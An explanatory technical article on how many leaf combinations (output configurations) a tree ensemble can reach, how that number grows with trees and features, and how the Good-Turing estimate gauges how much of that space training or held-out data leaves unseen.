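# Can a finite training set reveal the reachable behaviour of a tree ensemble or other model?

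## What counts as reachable behaviour in a tree ensemble?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Both do well on tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature. Yajima and Matsui (2026) note in *PINE* that tree ensembles are used in medicine and finance. A learning algorithm builds the trees from a training set, a finite list of examples with known answers. The trees do not change after training, and the model returns an output for any input, including inputs unlike any in the training set.

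Tree ensembles are a good case for studying how much the training set alone can reveal about those other responses, because everything a tree ensemble can do fits in a finite, though very long, list. We can therefore say exactly what it means for a behaviour on that list to be missing from the data.

### From one tree to many

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test, at the root, compares one feature with a threshold, for instance by checking whether age is below 50. A yes leads down the left branch and a no down the right, to another test or to a leaf. A leaf is an end node that holds a single output value, which the tree assigns to every input that arrives there.

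Each leaf covers a definite part of the input space. Collect the conditions along the path from the root to the leaf, and the inputs that meet all of them form a box, meaning an interval on every feature. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, give the example of a leaf whose box contains everyone with age below 50 and height of at least 200. Body-mass index is free to take any value there, since no test on the path involves it. The boxes of one tree do not overlap and leave no gaps, so every input lands in exactly one leaf. (Some trees test weighted combinations of features, and their leaves cover regions with slanted sides. The standard software libraries normally test one feature at a time.)

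A tree's output is therefore constant inside each box and jumps at the edges. *Decision Trees*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, lists this as a drawback and describes trees as "not good at extrapolation". Beyond the last threshold on a feature, the output stays the same however extreme the value becomes.

Random forests and boosted trees differ in how they grow. A random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages the results. Boosting trains the trees one after another, each to make up for the errors of those before it, and adds the results. Once training is over the difference hardly matters, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, point out, because one formula covers both:

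f(x) = p( t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t_M(x) )

Here M is the number of trees, each t(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in one tree, and p is a finishing step. In a random forest, p divides the sum by M, while in a plain boosted model it leaves the sum unchanged. A classifier then turns the scores into a label, usually by taking the class with the highest score.

To evaluate an ensemble on an input, one finds the leaf that the input reaches in each tree. The ordered list of these leaves is the input's output configuration, which determines the sum of the leaf values and therefore the final output. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, write OC(x) = (l₁, …, l_M) for the configuration of an input x. They define the configuration space as { OC(x) : x in X }, the set of all configurations that inputs in the domain X can produce.

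The configuration space excludes many combinations of leaves. A combination of one leaf from each tree belongs to it only if the boxes of all its leaves share at least one point. The shared region is also a box, and the ensemble's output is constant on it. In a loan-eligibility example from *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025), three trees with 3, 4 and 2 leaves give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations before this condition is applied.

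Checking a single list of leaves is easy. Some input fits the list exactly when, on every feature, the leaves' highest lower bound is below their lowest upper bound. Comparing the leaves two at a time is enough, because intervals on a line that overlap pairwise always have a point in common. This lets Devos and colleagues treat an ensemble as a graph, with a dot for every leaf and a line between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. An output configuration is then a choice of one dot per tree in which every pair is connected by a line. Checking every list is hard because the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of trees.

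### A two-tree example

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani illustrate the point with the smallest ensemble that shows it, which has two trees and one real-valued feature, x. Tree 1 splits at 0, with leaf A for x ≤ 0 and leaf B for x > 0. Tree 2 splits at 5, with leaf C for x ≤ 5 and leaf D for x > 5. Suppose A holds the value 1, B holds 2, C holds 4 and D holds 3, and the ensemble adds the values of the two leaves that x reaches.

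| Leaf pair | Conditions | Inputs that fit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 5 | x ≤ 0 | 5 |
| B, C | x > 0 and x ≤ 5 | 0 < x ≤ 5 | 6 |
| B, D | x > 0 and x > 5 | x > 5 | 5 |
| A, D | x ≤ 0 and x > 5 | none | 4, never produced |

There are four pairs of leaves, but only three are in the configuration space. A and D never occur together because no number is both at most 0 and above 5. Adding the smallest leaf value of each tree would suggest a minimum output of 4, but the ensemble can only output 5 or 6.

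### Reachable, probable and observed

A configuration is reachable if at least one input in the stated domain produces it, however unlikely that input is. It is probable if inputs from the input source produce it with more than negligible frequency, where the threshold for "negligible" is a choice. It is observed if at least one example in a particular dataset produces it. The same terms apply to an output or a label.

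Suppose the values of x come from an instrument. About nine readings in ten are at or below 0, one in ten is between 0 and 5, and one in a million is above 5. The dataset consists of ten independent readings. The pair (B, D) is reachable, since x = 6 produces it, but it is improbable by any ordinary standard. The pair (B, C) is probable, but the chance that none of the ten readings produces it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it is unobserved in roughly one such dataset out of three.

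An observed configuration also need not be probable. The one-in-a-million reading may appear in the dataset by luck, or an engineer may have added x = 6 on purpose. The only secure implication is that an observed configuration is reachable, provided the example that produced it lies in the stated domain.

A model of earthquake damage shows that reachable behaviour can differ from the outcomes in the training data. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) trained a boosted ensemble of 100 trees to predict whether the ground will spread sideways. The dataset covers 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four features: groundwater depth, ground slope, strength of shaking, and distance to the nearest free face, such as a river bank. The model was right on 82.5% of the test sites. Kumar then stated a rule that a sensible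 model should obey. It should not predict spreading at a site more than 2.5 km from a free face with shaking below 0.35 g. Only four training sites meet those conditions, and the ground spread at none of them. But a solver working from the trees found an input at 2.501 km and 0.33 g for which the model gives spreading a probability of 54%, so a prediction that breaks the rule is reachable. The solver's result doesn't show how often such a site would occur, and four sites are too few to say much about it.

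The difference between reachable and probable behaviour also affects how far an ensemble can be pruned, which means removing trees to make it smaller and faster. An earlier pruning method, FIPE, removes trees only if the predicted label stays the same for every possible input. Yajima and Matsui require the labels to stay the same only for sufficiently plausible inputs. They score plausibility with a simple statistical model of the data and use held-out examples to set a cut-off. A future input from the same source as those examples falls inside the cut-off with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. On a synthetic two-feature problem with 30 trees, FIPE could go down to 11 trees and the newer method to 4, because FIPE also had to preserve labels in places where data hardly ever fall.

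Researchers sometimes use whether inputs have been observed as a proxy for whether they are probable. In *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) look for the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, such as the rise in salary that would make a loan applicant eligible. The nearest such input may not resemble any real applicant, so they search only the regions that contain at least one data point, which they call live regions. They treat these regions as a rough estimate of where data are dense, with zero density everywhere else. This is a reasonable way to get realistic suggestions quickly, but it would estimate probability badly in the instrument example, where one dataset in three would assign zero probability to a configuration that occurs in a tenth of readings.

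### New configurations and new outputs

A configuration missing from a dataset may still produce an output that the dataset contains. In the two-tree example, (A, C) and (B, D) both give 5. A dataset with no input value above 5 never shows (B, D), but it very likely shows an output of 5 from (A, C). If the model then turns its sum into a label, such as "high" for anything above 4.5, all three configurations get the same label, and a single example is enough to show it.

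Large ensembles also have this redundancy, and faithful pruning depends on it. When FIPE cut the synthetic ensemble from 30 trees to 11, every output configuration changed because the list of leaves became shorter, but no input's label changed.

The combination of leaves an input reaches does not determine whether the output is wrong. An input can reach a combination that no training example reached and still get the right answer; otherwise, good performance on new data would be very hard to explain. The model can also be wrong on a combination that appears many times in the training set. Judging an output wrong requires a standard from outside the model. Kumar used screening rules with thresholds chosen for Christchurch. The 54% prediction breaks one of those rules, which is good reason to distrust it, though Kumar presents the thresholds as engineering bounds for one area, not as laws of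 physics.

### The input domain

Reachability also depends on which inputs count as possible. If x in the two-tree example is a waiting time in days and must be at least 1, leaf A is unreachable and only two configurations remain. If x must be a whole number and a third tree splits at 5.5, the box between 5 and 5.5 contains no possible inputs, although it would if x could be any real number.

Restrictions on a single feature are simple to impose. If a question concerns only people over 60, as in an example from Devos and colleagues, we can discard any leaf that requires age below 40, along with every configuration that contains it. Restrictions that tie features together are easier to overlook. Datasets often store a category such as colour as one yes-or-no column per colour, with exactly one yes for each item. If one tree tests the red column and another tests the blue, their "yes" boxes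 overlap because the tests use different features, but no item can have a yes in both columns. Comparing the boxes in pairs will not reveal this conflict, so someone has to state the rule separately.

Leaving out the rules that real inputs obey can distort results. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) warns that combinations of paths that are logically valid but impossible in practice can yield exceedingly large outputs. An analyst who omits the rules may then report an extreme that no real input will trigger. The paper also concedes, in a case study on football data, that it is difficult to list all the rules of a real domain. The stated domain is therefore usually somewhat wider than the true one, and some configurations that count as reachable cannot occur in practice.

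A domain can also be too narrow. Kumar limited the earthquake analysis to rounded ranges of the observed data, with shaking between 0.33 g and 0.57 g and slopes up to 10.5%. Two of the 7,291 sites fall outside these ranges, one with a slope of 10.9% and the other with shaking of 0.329 g. A configuration that only those two sites produce would strictly be unreachable under the definition, even though it was observed. The model will still return a prediction for a site outside the ranges, but the proofs do not cover that site.

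In the two-tree example, if x can be any real number and the training inputs are −3, −1 and 2, the trees give (A, C) twice and (B, C) once. Those two configurations are observed, and therefore reachable. (B, D) is missing only because the training data has no value above 5, whereas no real number can produce (A, D). Someone who has only the inputs and the leaves they reached cannot tell these cases apart. Checking the two thresholds by eye is enough here, but it will not be with hundreds of trees. Three inputs are also weak evidence of how probable each configuration is, and they are evidence at all only if future inputs come from the same source. For a given ensemble and a stated domain, the precise question is whether a finite list of training inputs can establish which configurations are reachable, which are probable, or only which have been observed.

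## How fast does the number of output configurations grow?

To judge how much of a configuration space a training set has covered, we need to know how large the space is. We can calculate two upper limits on its size from the trees alone, one from the number of leaves in each tree and the other from the thresholds in the tests. Neither limit gives the exact number for a realistic ensemble, but together they explain most of what researchers have found by counting configurations.

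### The leaf bound

An output configuration takes one leaf from each of the M trees, so the number of configurations can't exceed the product of the leaf counts:

L₁ × L₂ × … × L_M

This is the leaf bound, which gave 24 combinations for the three trees in the loan example. A tree of depth d, whose longest path has d tests, has at most 2^d leaves, because each level of tests at most doubles the number of paths. The leaf bound for M full trees of depth d is therefore 2^(dM). Each additional tree multiplies the bound by 32 if the depth is 5, and by 1,024 if the depth is 10.

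Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that an ensemble reaches this limit when its trees have no features in common. Leaves from different trees then depend on different features, so their conditions cannot conflict. If two trees test the same feature, the number falls below the limit, because they have at least one pair of leaves that no input can reach together, like A and D in the two-tree example. An ensemble with more trees than features must contain such a pair if each tree has at least one test.

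### The grid bound

The other limit depends on where the tests cut the features. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, cut the range of each feature at every threshold that occurs anywhere in the ensemble. If feature j has k_j distinct thresholds, this produces k_j + 1 intervals. One interval from each feature makes a box, called a cell, and with n features the number of cells is:

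(k₁ + 1) × (k₂ + 1) × … × (k_n + 1)

Two inputs in the same cell lie on the same side of every threshold. Every test in every tree has the same result for both, so they reach the same leaves and have the same output configuration. The number of cells is therefore an upper limit on the number of configurations, called the grid bound. A feature that no tree tests has no thresholds and contributes a factor of 1, so the bound depends on the number of features the trees use, which may be smaller than the number of columns in the data.

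In the two-tree example, the thresholds 0 and 5 divide the line into three cells. The grid bound of 3 is exact there, while the leaf bound is 4.

The grid bound often exceeds the number of configurations because one configuration can cover several cells. For example, suppose a single tree tests x at 0 and then, only if x is above 0, tests y at 3. It has three leaves and so three configurations, but the grid has 2 × 2 = 4 cells. The two cells with x ≤ 0 belong to the same leaf because the tree never tests y there.

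The input domain can lower the grid bound further. A yes-or-no feature has two possible values, so it contributes a factor of at most 2, however many trees test it. A pixel with 256 grey levels contributes a factor of at most 256. If every feature has a finite number of values, adding trees cannot raise the number of configurations above the product of those numbers.

### How shared features slow the growth

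The difference between the two bounds is easiest to see with trees that have one test each. Each tree has 2 leaves, so the leaf bound for twenty of them is always 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The actual number of configurations depends on how the tests are distributed among the features. The table assumes that all thresholds on a feature differ.

| Features used | Trees per feature | Output configurations |
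|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 11² = 121 |
| 4 | 5 | 6⁴ = 1,296 |
| 10 | 2 | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 |
| 20 | 1 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |

These numbers are exact because crossing the threshold in a one-test tree always changes the leaf, so every cell of the grid has its own configuration. The twentieth tree adds one configuration to the existing 20 if all the trees test the same feature, but doubles the number from 524,288 to 1,048,576 if each tests a different one.

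The result is similar for larger trees. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 5 on 8 features, each tree with all 32 possible leaves, has a leaf bound of 32¹⁰⁰, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The grid bound depends on the number of thresholds. Each tree has 31 tests, so the ensemble has 3,100. The grid is largest if all the thresholds differ and are divided equally among the features, about 387.5 each. It then has about 388.5⁸ cells, or 5.2 × 10²⁰. The number of configurations cannot exceed the number of cells, so the leaf bound is too high by a factor of at least 10¹²⁹.

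The next table gives both bounds for ensembles of different sizes, again with full trees of depth 5 on 8 features. For the grid bound, it shows the largest possible value.

| Trees | Leaf bound | Grid bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 3.2 × 10⁵ |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁹ |
| 8 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 5.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 200 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 1.3 × 10²³ |

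The bounds are equal at 8 trees because there are 8 features. In general, M trees with L leaves each have M(L − 1) tests in total, which can form a grid of at most (M(L − 1)/n + 1)^n cells on n features. When M = n, this is L^n, which equals the leaf bound. The leaf bound is lower when there are fewer trees than features, and the grid bound is lower when there are more.

As long as an ensemble has fewer trees than features, the number of configurations can grow exponentially, by a factor of up to L for each new tree. This exponential growth cannot continue if the number of features and the size of the trees stay fixed. Doubling the number of trees squares the leaf bound but multiplies the largest grid bound by less than 2^n. With 8 features, that factor is 256, and going from 100 trees to 101 raises the largest grid bound by about 8%. Long-run growth is exponential in the number of trees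 only if new trees keep adding new features.

Slower growth still leads to very large numbers. A computer listing a billion configurations per second would need more than 16,000 years to list 5.2 × 10²⁰ of them.

### Listing the configurations one tree at a time

Both bounds are only ceilings. To find the exact number, one has to work out which combinations of leaves are possible, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada give a simple algorithm for this:

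1. Start a list with the leaves of the first tree and their boxes.
2. Take the next tree. Intersect every box on the list with the box of every leaf in that tree.
3. Make a new list of the non-empty intersections, each with the leaves that produced it, and delete the old list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining trees. The last list is the configuration space.

The algorithm can safely drop an empty intersection, because if no input satisfies the conditions of the first few leaves, none will satisfy those conditions plus another leaf's. The list never gets shorter, because the leaves of the next tree cover the whole input space, so every box on the list overlaps with at least one of them.

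In the two-tree example, with splits at 0 and 5, the list contains (A, C), (B, C) and (B, D) after the second tree. If we add a third tree that splits x at 2, with leaf E for x ≤ 2 and leaf F for x > 2, the algorithm checks 3 × 2 = 6 intersections. It discards (A, C, F), which would require x to be at most 0 and above 2, and (B, D, E), which would require x to be above 5 and at most 2. Four configurations remain. The algorithm never checks the two combinations that begin with (A, D), because it discarded that pair one step earlier.

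If the third tree had split on a second feature, y, all six intersections would have been non-empty. A new threshold on x adds one configuration here, while a first threshold on y doubles the number of configurations.

The work at each step is the length of the current list times the number of leaves in the next tree. When most combinations of leaves are impossible, this is far less work than checking them all. It doesn't help if the configuration space itself is enormous, because the algorithm must still produce every entry. VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verification tool, follows one combination at a time through the trees and abandons it as soon as its box is empty. It therefore doesn't have to store a complete list, but its running time still rises with the number of configurations. According to *OC-space*, a 2026 paper on verifying tree ensembles, computing the complete list is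 often feasible in practice.

### Counts from trained ensembles

Devos and colleagues used Veritas, a tool for analysing tree ensembles, to count the configurations of three small ensembles. They trained the ensembles on the California housing dataset, which has 8 features and 20,600 examples, using XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, and limited the depth to 5. The bounds in the table are the largest possible for trees of that depth.

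| Trees | Configurations | Leaf bound | Grid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62,248 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 7 | 173,826 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 8 | 385,214 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹² |

Eight shallow trees have almost 19 times as many configurations as the dataset has examples. The counts are still far below both bounds. The leaf bound grows from about 17,000 times the count at 6 trees to nearly 3 million times the count at 8 trees. With only 8 features, most combinations of leaves contain a conflict.

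The count grows at a rate closer to the grid bound's. The seventh tree multiplied the count by 2.8 and the eighth by 2.2, while the largest grid bound rises by factors of 3.3 and 2.8. The counts are much lower than the number of grid cells because a test deep inside a tree divides only the part of the space that reaches it, whereas the grid extends every threshold across the whole space. Three counts on one dataset are too few to establish how growth would continue, though we would expect the factor to fall with so few features.

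Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found the same slowing with six inputs. They trained ensembles to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide, using 30,000 simulated examples that recorded the vehicles' relative position, speed, direction and rotation. With trees of depth 10, each added tree increased the number of configurations, but by a smaller factor than the one before. For 20 full trees of this depth, the leaf bound is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ and the largest grid bound on six features is about 1.6 × 10²¹. The tool could only have finished counting if the true numbers were far lower than either bound.

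Boosted ensembles in this experiment consistently had fewer configurations than random forests with the same number of trees and depth. This may be partly because the boosted trees came from CatBoost, a library that by default uses the same test at every node on a given level of a tree. A CatBoost tree of depth 10 then has only 10 different tests, while an ordinary full tree has 1,023. For 20 CatBoost trees of that depth on six features, the largest grid bound is about 1.6 × 10⁹. If this explanation is right, the difference may not carry over to boosting libraries that choose a separate test for each node.

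On images of handwritten digits, by contrast, where each of 784 pixels is a feature, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that the number of configurations grew exponentially up to four trees, with no sign of slowing. The trees again had depth 10. They attribute the growth to the small number of pixels that the trees share, which means that conflicts rule out few combinations. They have no count for five trees because they stopped that run, unfinished, after 72 hours on a desktop processor. The leaf bound rises from 1.1 × 10¹² for four trees to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for five, and with so many features the grid bound is too loose to be useful at this size.

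Narrowing the input domain made the digit ensembles manageable. In a different test, the two researchers allowed tiny changes to a known image inside a window of 5 × 5 pixels, which they moved across the image. At each position 25 pixels could vary, and each of the other 759 contributed a factor of 1 to the grid bound because it was fixed. The tool could then analyse random forests of 25 trees and boosted ensembles of up to 300. The largest boosted ensemble took 1,551 seconds for the whole set of test images. The number of features free to vary had been a greater obstacle than the number of trees. These results cover only inputs very close to the test images, and most of the configuration space lies elsewhere.

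Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada ran their algorithm on random forests for the Breast cancer, Spambase, Letter, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Adult datasets. They stopped counting at 5 million configurations. The number passed a million with a handful of trees, though it was far below the leaf bound. The trees were much larger than those in the housing experiment because they were fully grown. Their average depth ranged from 8.9 for Breast cancer to 48.9 for Adult. Larger trees have more leaves to combine and more thresholds dividing the features, so both bounds rise faster with each tree.

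They also counted regions for forests of oblique trees, which test weighted combinations of features. The number of regions grew significantly more slowly, though still exponentially over the range they examined. The size of the trees is a better explanation for this than their slanted cuts. The oblique trees had a fixed depth of 8 and therefore at most 256 leaves each, so each added tree could multiply the leaf bound by at most 256. The slanted cuts are unlikely to be the reason because the grid bound doesn't apply to them, and they can divide a space into more pieces than the same number of cuts parallel to the axes. On a flat surface, three slanted lines can make seven pieces, while three lines parallel to the axes can make at most six. However, the experiment compared small oblique trees with mostly much deeper ordinary ones, so it cannot separate the effect of slant from the effect of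 size.

### The influence of the training data

More training data can also make the configuration space larger or smaller, because it changes the trees.

Vidal and colleagues tested an algorithm that converts a random forest into the smallest single tree that labels every input as the forest does. In the worst case the algorithm has to consider every box that can be built from neighbouring cells of the grid, so its running time indirectly indicates the grid's size. On the FICO credit dataset, they varied the number of features from 2 to 17, trees from 3 to 20 and examples from 250 to 10,459. The running time rose exponentially with the number of features and much less with the number of trees, as the grid bound suggests. It fell when they used more examples, as the trees became more alike and the ensemble had fewer distinct thresholds.

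Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani saw the opposite when they enlarged the collision dataset with 750,000 slightly altered copies of its examples. Trees that had stopped short of the maximum depth grew longer branches, which gave the random forests more combinations of paths. For a forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 20, the time needed to check its resistance to small input changes rose from 2,520 seconds to 53,387 seconds.

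The depth limits probably account for the disagreement. Vidal and colleagues limited trees to a depth of 3, so a tree had at most 8 leaves however much data it was given, and extra examples could only make its choice of tests more stable. Trees with a depth limit of 20 could add more leaves as the data grew. The experiments also added different kinds of examples, real records in one and noisy copies in the other. Both measured running time, so they are only indirect evidence about the number of configurations.

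### Fewer labels and fewer plausible inputs

A large configuration space may contain only a few regions with different labels. The forests that Vidal and colleagues converted had ten trees with a maximum depth of 3. On a breast-cancer dataset, the ten trees had an average of 61.1 leaves in total, which implies a leaf bound of roughly 70 million, but a single tree reproduced every label with an average of 890 leaves. On a dataset called HTRU2, the forests had an average of 42.6 leaves, for a leaf bound of about 2 million, and a single tree needed only 12. Many configurations had merged into regions with one label. This helps only if labels are all that matter, since the scores behind them can still differ between configurations.

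The number of probable configurations can also be much smaller than the number of reachable ones. Yajima and Matsui derive an upper limit on the number of plausible discrete input states on which their pruning method must preserve the labels. A state is plausible if their statistical model gives it a probability of at least e^(−τ), where τ is the cut-off. The probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most e^τ plausible states. If the minimum probability is one in a million, there are at most a million plausible states, no matter how many trees the ensemble has.

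If each state lies within a single cell of the grid, the same limit applies to the configurations that those states produce. But a finer grid divides the same probability among more states, so each becomes less probable. To keep the same share of future inputs inside the plausible set, an analyst may then have to accept less probable states, which raises the limit again.

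## How much of the configuration space does training data visit?

A dataset of N examples can cover at most N output configurations, one for each example. The 20,600 California housing examples can cover at most 33% of the configurations of the 6-tree ensemble, 12% for 7 trees, and 5.3% for 8 trees. The true shares are lower if any two examples have the same configuration. Even eight trees is a very small ensemble. If a larger one had ten million configurations, the same examples could cover at most 0.2% of them.

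### Counting observed configurations

Counting the observed configurations is easy, however large the space is. It means running each example through the trees, listing the leaves it reaches, and counting the distinct lists. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada did this for many forests, and the table shows some of their results for random forests of 100 ordinary trees.

| Dataset | Examples | Observed configurations | Ratio |
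|---|---|---|---|
| Climate simulations | 432 | 432 | 100% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 55,000 | 55,000 | 100% |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 104,051 | 103,692 | 99.7% |
| Letter | 16,000 | 14,532 | 91% |
| Breast cancer | 559 | 337 | 60% |
| Swarm | 18,647 | 8,607 | 46% |
| Ailerons (aircraft control) | 7,154 | 1,106 | 15% |

On the datasets where they tracked the number of observed configurations as trees were added, it came close to N after a handful of trees. They conclude that any practical forest of ordinary trees will have about N observed configurations, with nearly every example alone in its region. This fits the first four rows but not the last three. The Ailerons trees were small, averaging 18 leaves, compared with 9,369 for MNIST. In the Swarm forest, adding 900 more trees raised the count to 12,901, so many of the examples that had shared a configuration were not identical.

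Forests of oblique trees needed well over ten trees for the number of distinct configurations to approach N. With 30 trees, the count was 50,711 for MNIST but only 214 for Spambase, a dataset of about 3,600 emails. Tree size again explains much of this, since the oblique Spambase trees had fewer than 8 leaves on average and the ordinary ones almost 600. But trees can separate the examples without being fully grown. In an ensemble of 100 ordinary trees built with the boosting method AdaBoost and limited to a depth of 8, all 55,000 MNIST examples had different configurations.

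Once every training example has its own configuration, the number of observed configurations cannot rise. More trees can still enlarge the configuration space, which lowers the share observed.

### Three ways to measure the share

A small share of the configurations may contain most of the inputs that occur in practice. We can measure how much of the space a dataset covers by the number of configurations it has visited, the volume of input space they occupy, or the probability that a new input lands in one of them.

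The measures differ even for the earlier two-tree example, where the splits are at 0 and 5. One instrument reading in ten is above 0, and one in a million is above 5. Suppose x can range from −10 to 10.

| Observed configurations | Share by count | Share by volume | Share by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, C) | 33% | 50% | about 90% |
| (A, C) and (B, C) | 67% | 75% | 99.9999% |

The volume share depends on where the domain ends. If x could go up to 90, the two configurations in the second row would occupy 15% of the range instead of 75%, but the instrument would produce them just as often. Measuring a feature on a logarithmic scale would also change the volumes without changing the model or the data.

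Only the share by probability can be used to work out how often a new input will land in an unseen configuration. The rest of the probability, which belongs to configurations absent from the sample, is called the missing mass. It is about 10% in the first row and one in a million in the second.

### Estimating the missing mass

We can estimate the missing mass without knowing how many configurations exist. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, considered a naturalist who samples animals and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. The answer is approximately

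n₁ / n

where n is the number of animals sampled and n₁ is the number of species that occur exactly once in the sample. Good credits the idea to Alan Turing. According to McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Turing developed it during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Its operators chose three-letter sequences from a book and tended to choose the same entries again, and Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current entry had been used before.

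The formula works because we can treat each example in the sample as if it were the next input. Its configuration is new to the other n − 1 examples exactly when it occurs once in the full sample, so the fraction of examples with new configurations is n₁/n. Strictly, this estimates the probability of a new configuration after n − 1 examples, which is slightly higher than after n. McAllester and Schapire show that this makes the estimate too high by at most 1/n on average.

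Suppose we run 20,000 new examples through a finished forest, and 18,200 of them each reach a configuration that no other example in the sample reaches. The next input from the same source then has an estimated 18,200/20,000, or 91%, chance of reaching a configuration that none of the 20,000 reached.

With 20,000 examples, the estimate is too high by at most 0.005 percentage points on average, so most of its error comes from chance. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error with n examples is at worst about 0.61/n. The typical error here is therefore at most about 0.6 percentage points, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

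A guaranteed range has to be wider. McAllester and Schapire's best upper bound adds 6.5 points to the estimate at 95% confidence, so the missing mass in the example is at most 97.5%. Their lower bound is much weaker and allows a true value about 59 points below the estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites later results that limit how far the missing mass can be from its average in either direction. Combining these with a limit on the random error in n₁/n gives a range of about 88% to 94%, with 95% confidence for each end separately.

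The formula is less informative when the missing mass is tiny. A thousand readings from the instrument would almost certainly include (A, C) and (B, C) many times but never (B, D). No configuration would occur exactly once, so the estimate would be 0. The difference from the true value of one in a million is small, but the estimate doesn't show how rare the unseen configuration is. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator can reliably keep the ratio of the estimate to the true value close to 1, even as the sample grows.

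### Why the estimate needs held-out data

The formula assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source and that the categories do not depend on the sample. Training examples violate the second assumption because the learning algorithm used them to choose the splits. The estimate therefore needs examples from the same source that were not used in training.

Even for a single tree, training data can give a badly wrong estimate of the missing mass. Suppose an algorithm grows a tree until each of 1,000 training examples has its own leaf. Every leaf then occurs exactly once in the training data, so the formula gives a missing mass of 100%. But the true missing mass is 0, because every possible input falls in one of these leaves and each leaf contains a training example.

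For the same reason, we can't use the MNIST count in the table to estimate the missing mass. The 55,000 training examples produce 55,000 configurations, so the formula would again give 100%. The true value may well be high for a forest of 100 large trees, but we can't establish that from these examples.

When applied to held-out data, the formula estimates the missing mass of the held-out sample. The fraction of held-out examples whose configurations never occur in the training set estimates the training set's missing mass. If 18,000 out of 20,000 have such configurations, that missing mass is about 90%. To estimate the missing mass of both datasets combined, one counts the held-out examples whose configuration occurs once in the held-out sample and never in the training set, and divides by the size of the held-out sample.

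### Paths through a program

Software testers face a similar problem, because a program can follow many more paths through its code than they can list. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the species formula to fuzzing, which tests a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. In one example, the fuzzing tool AFL ran for 12 hours on the image-processing library libjpeg-turbo. It generated 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of which had occurred only once. The estimated missing mass was therefore 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million.

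Böhme used a related formula to estimate the total number of paths, and it suggested that AFL had found only 77.6% of those it could reach. The paths it seemed to have missed together accounted for only 7 in every million inputs.

The count was also harder to estimate. The figure of 77.6% implies a total of about 6,370 paths, but after a week of testing the estimated total was 5,408. The estimate of the missing mass was more accurate. In the next 12 hours, AFL generated another 61 million inputs and found about 150 new paths. The discovery rate estimated at the start of that period would have produced about 430 new paths, and the rate estimated at the end about 47, so we would expect a number in between.

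AFL does not draw its inputs independently, because it uses earlier discoveries to decide what to try next. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs and still found them reasonably accurate. But the estimates describe the inputs AFL generates, and people who use the library may send it a different mix of images. An estimate for a tree ensemble has the same limitation if the held-out data come from a different source than future inputs.

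### The effect of finer categories

The missing mass also depends on how finely we divide the inputs. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied recordings from wearable motion sensors. They sorted the recordings into 14 activities, then divided these by sensor tilt into 44 states, and then by movement intensity into 78. At each step, more of the probability fell in states with few examples. With a much finer division, about 95% of it was in states with fewer than five.

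The 95% is just the share of recordings in sparsely filled states. It is not an estimate of missing mass, because Pal and colleagues took each state's share of the sample as its probability, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero. The figure still shows how quickly a dataset becomes sparse as the number of categories grows.

Adding a tree to an ensemble divides the configurations in the same way. An unobserved configuration stays unobserved whichever leaf of the new tree we add to it, so for a given dataset the missing mass can rise but never fall. It can rise even when the model's outputs don't change. For example, adding enough trees whose leaves all hold the value 0 could put almost every new input in an unobserved configuration.

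### Why unseen configurations usually give sound outputs

If 91% of new inputs land in unseen configurations, we might expect the model to be wrong about most of them. But suppose that the same model is right on 95% of new inputs. Pal and colleagues split accuracy into two parts:

overall accuracy = (seen share × accuracy there) + (unseen share × accuracy there)

Seen configurations contain 9% of the inputs. Even if the model makes no mistakes on them, they contribute 9 of the 95 percentage points of accuracy. The other 86 must come from the 91% of inputs in unseen configurations, so average accuracy there is at least 86/91, or 94.5%. The model must therefore be right on most inputs in unseen configurations, though it could always be wrong on a small group of them.

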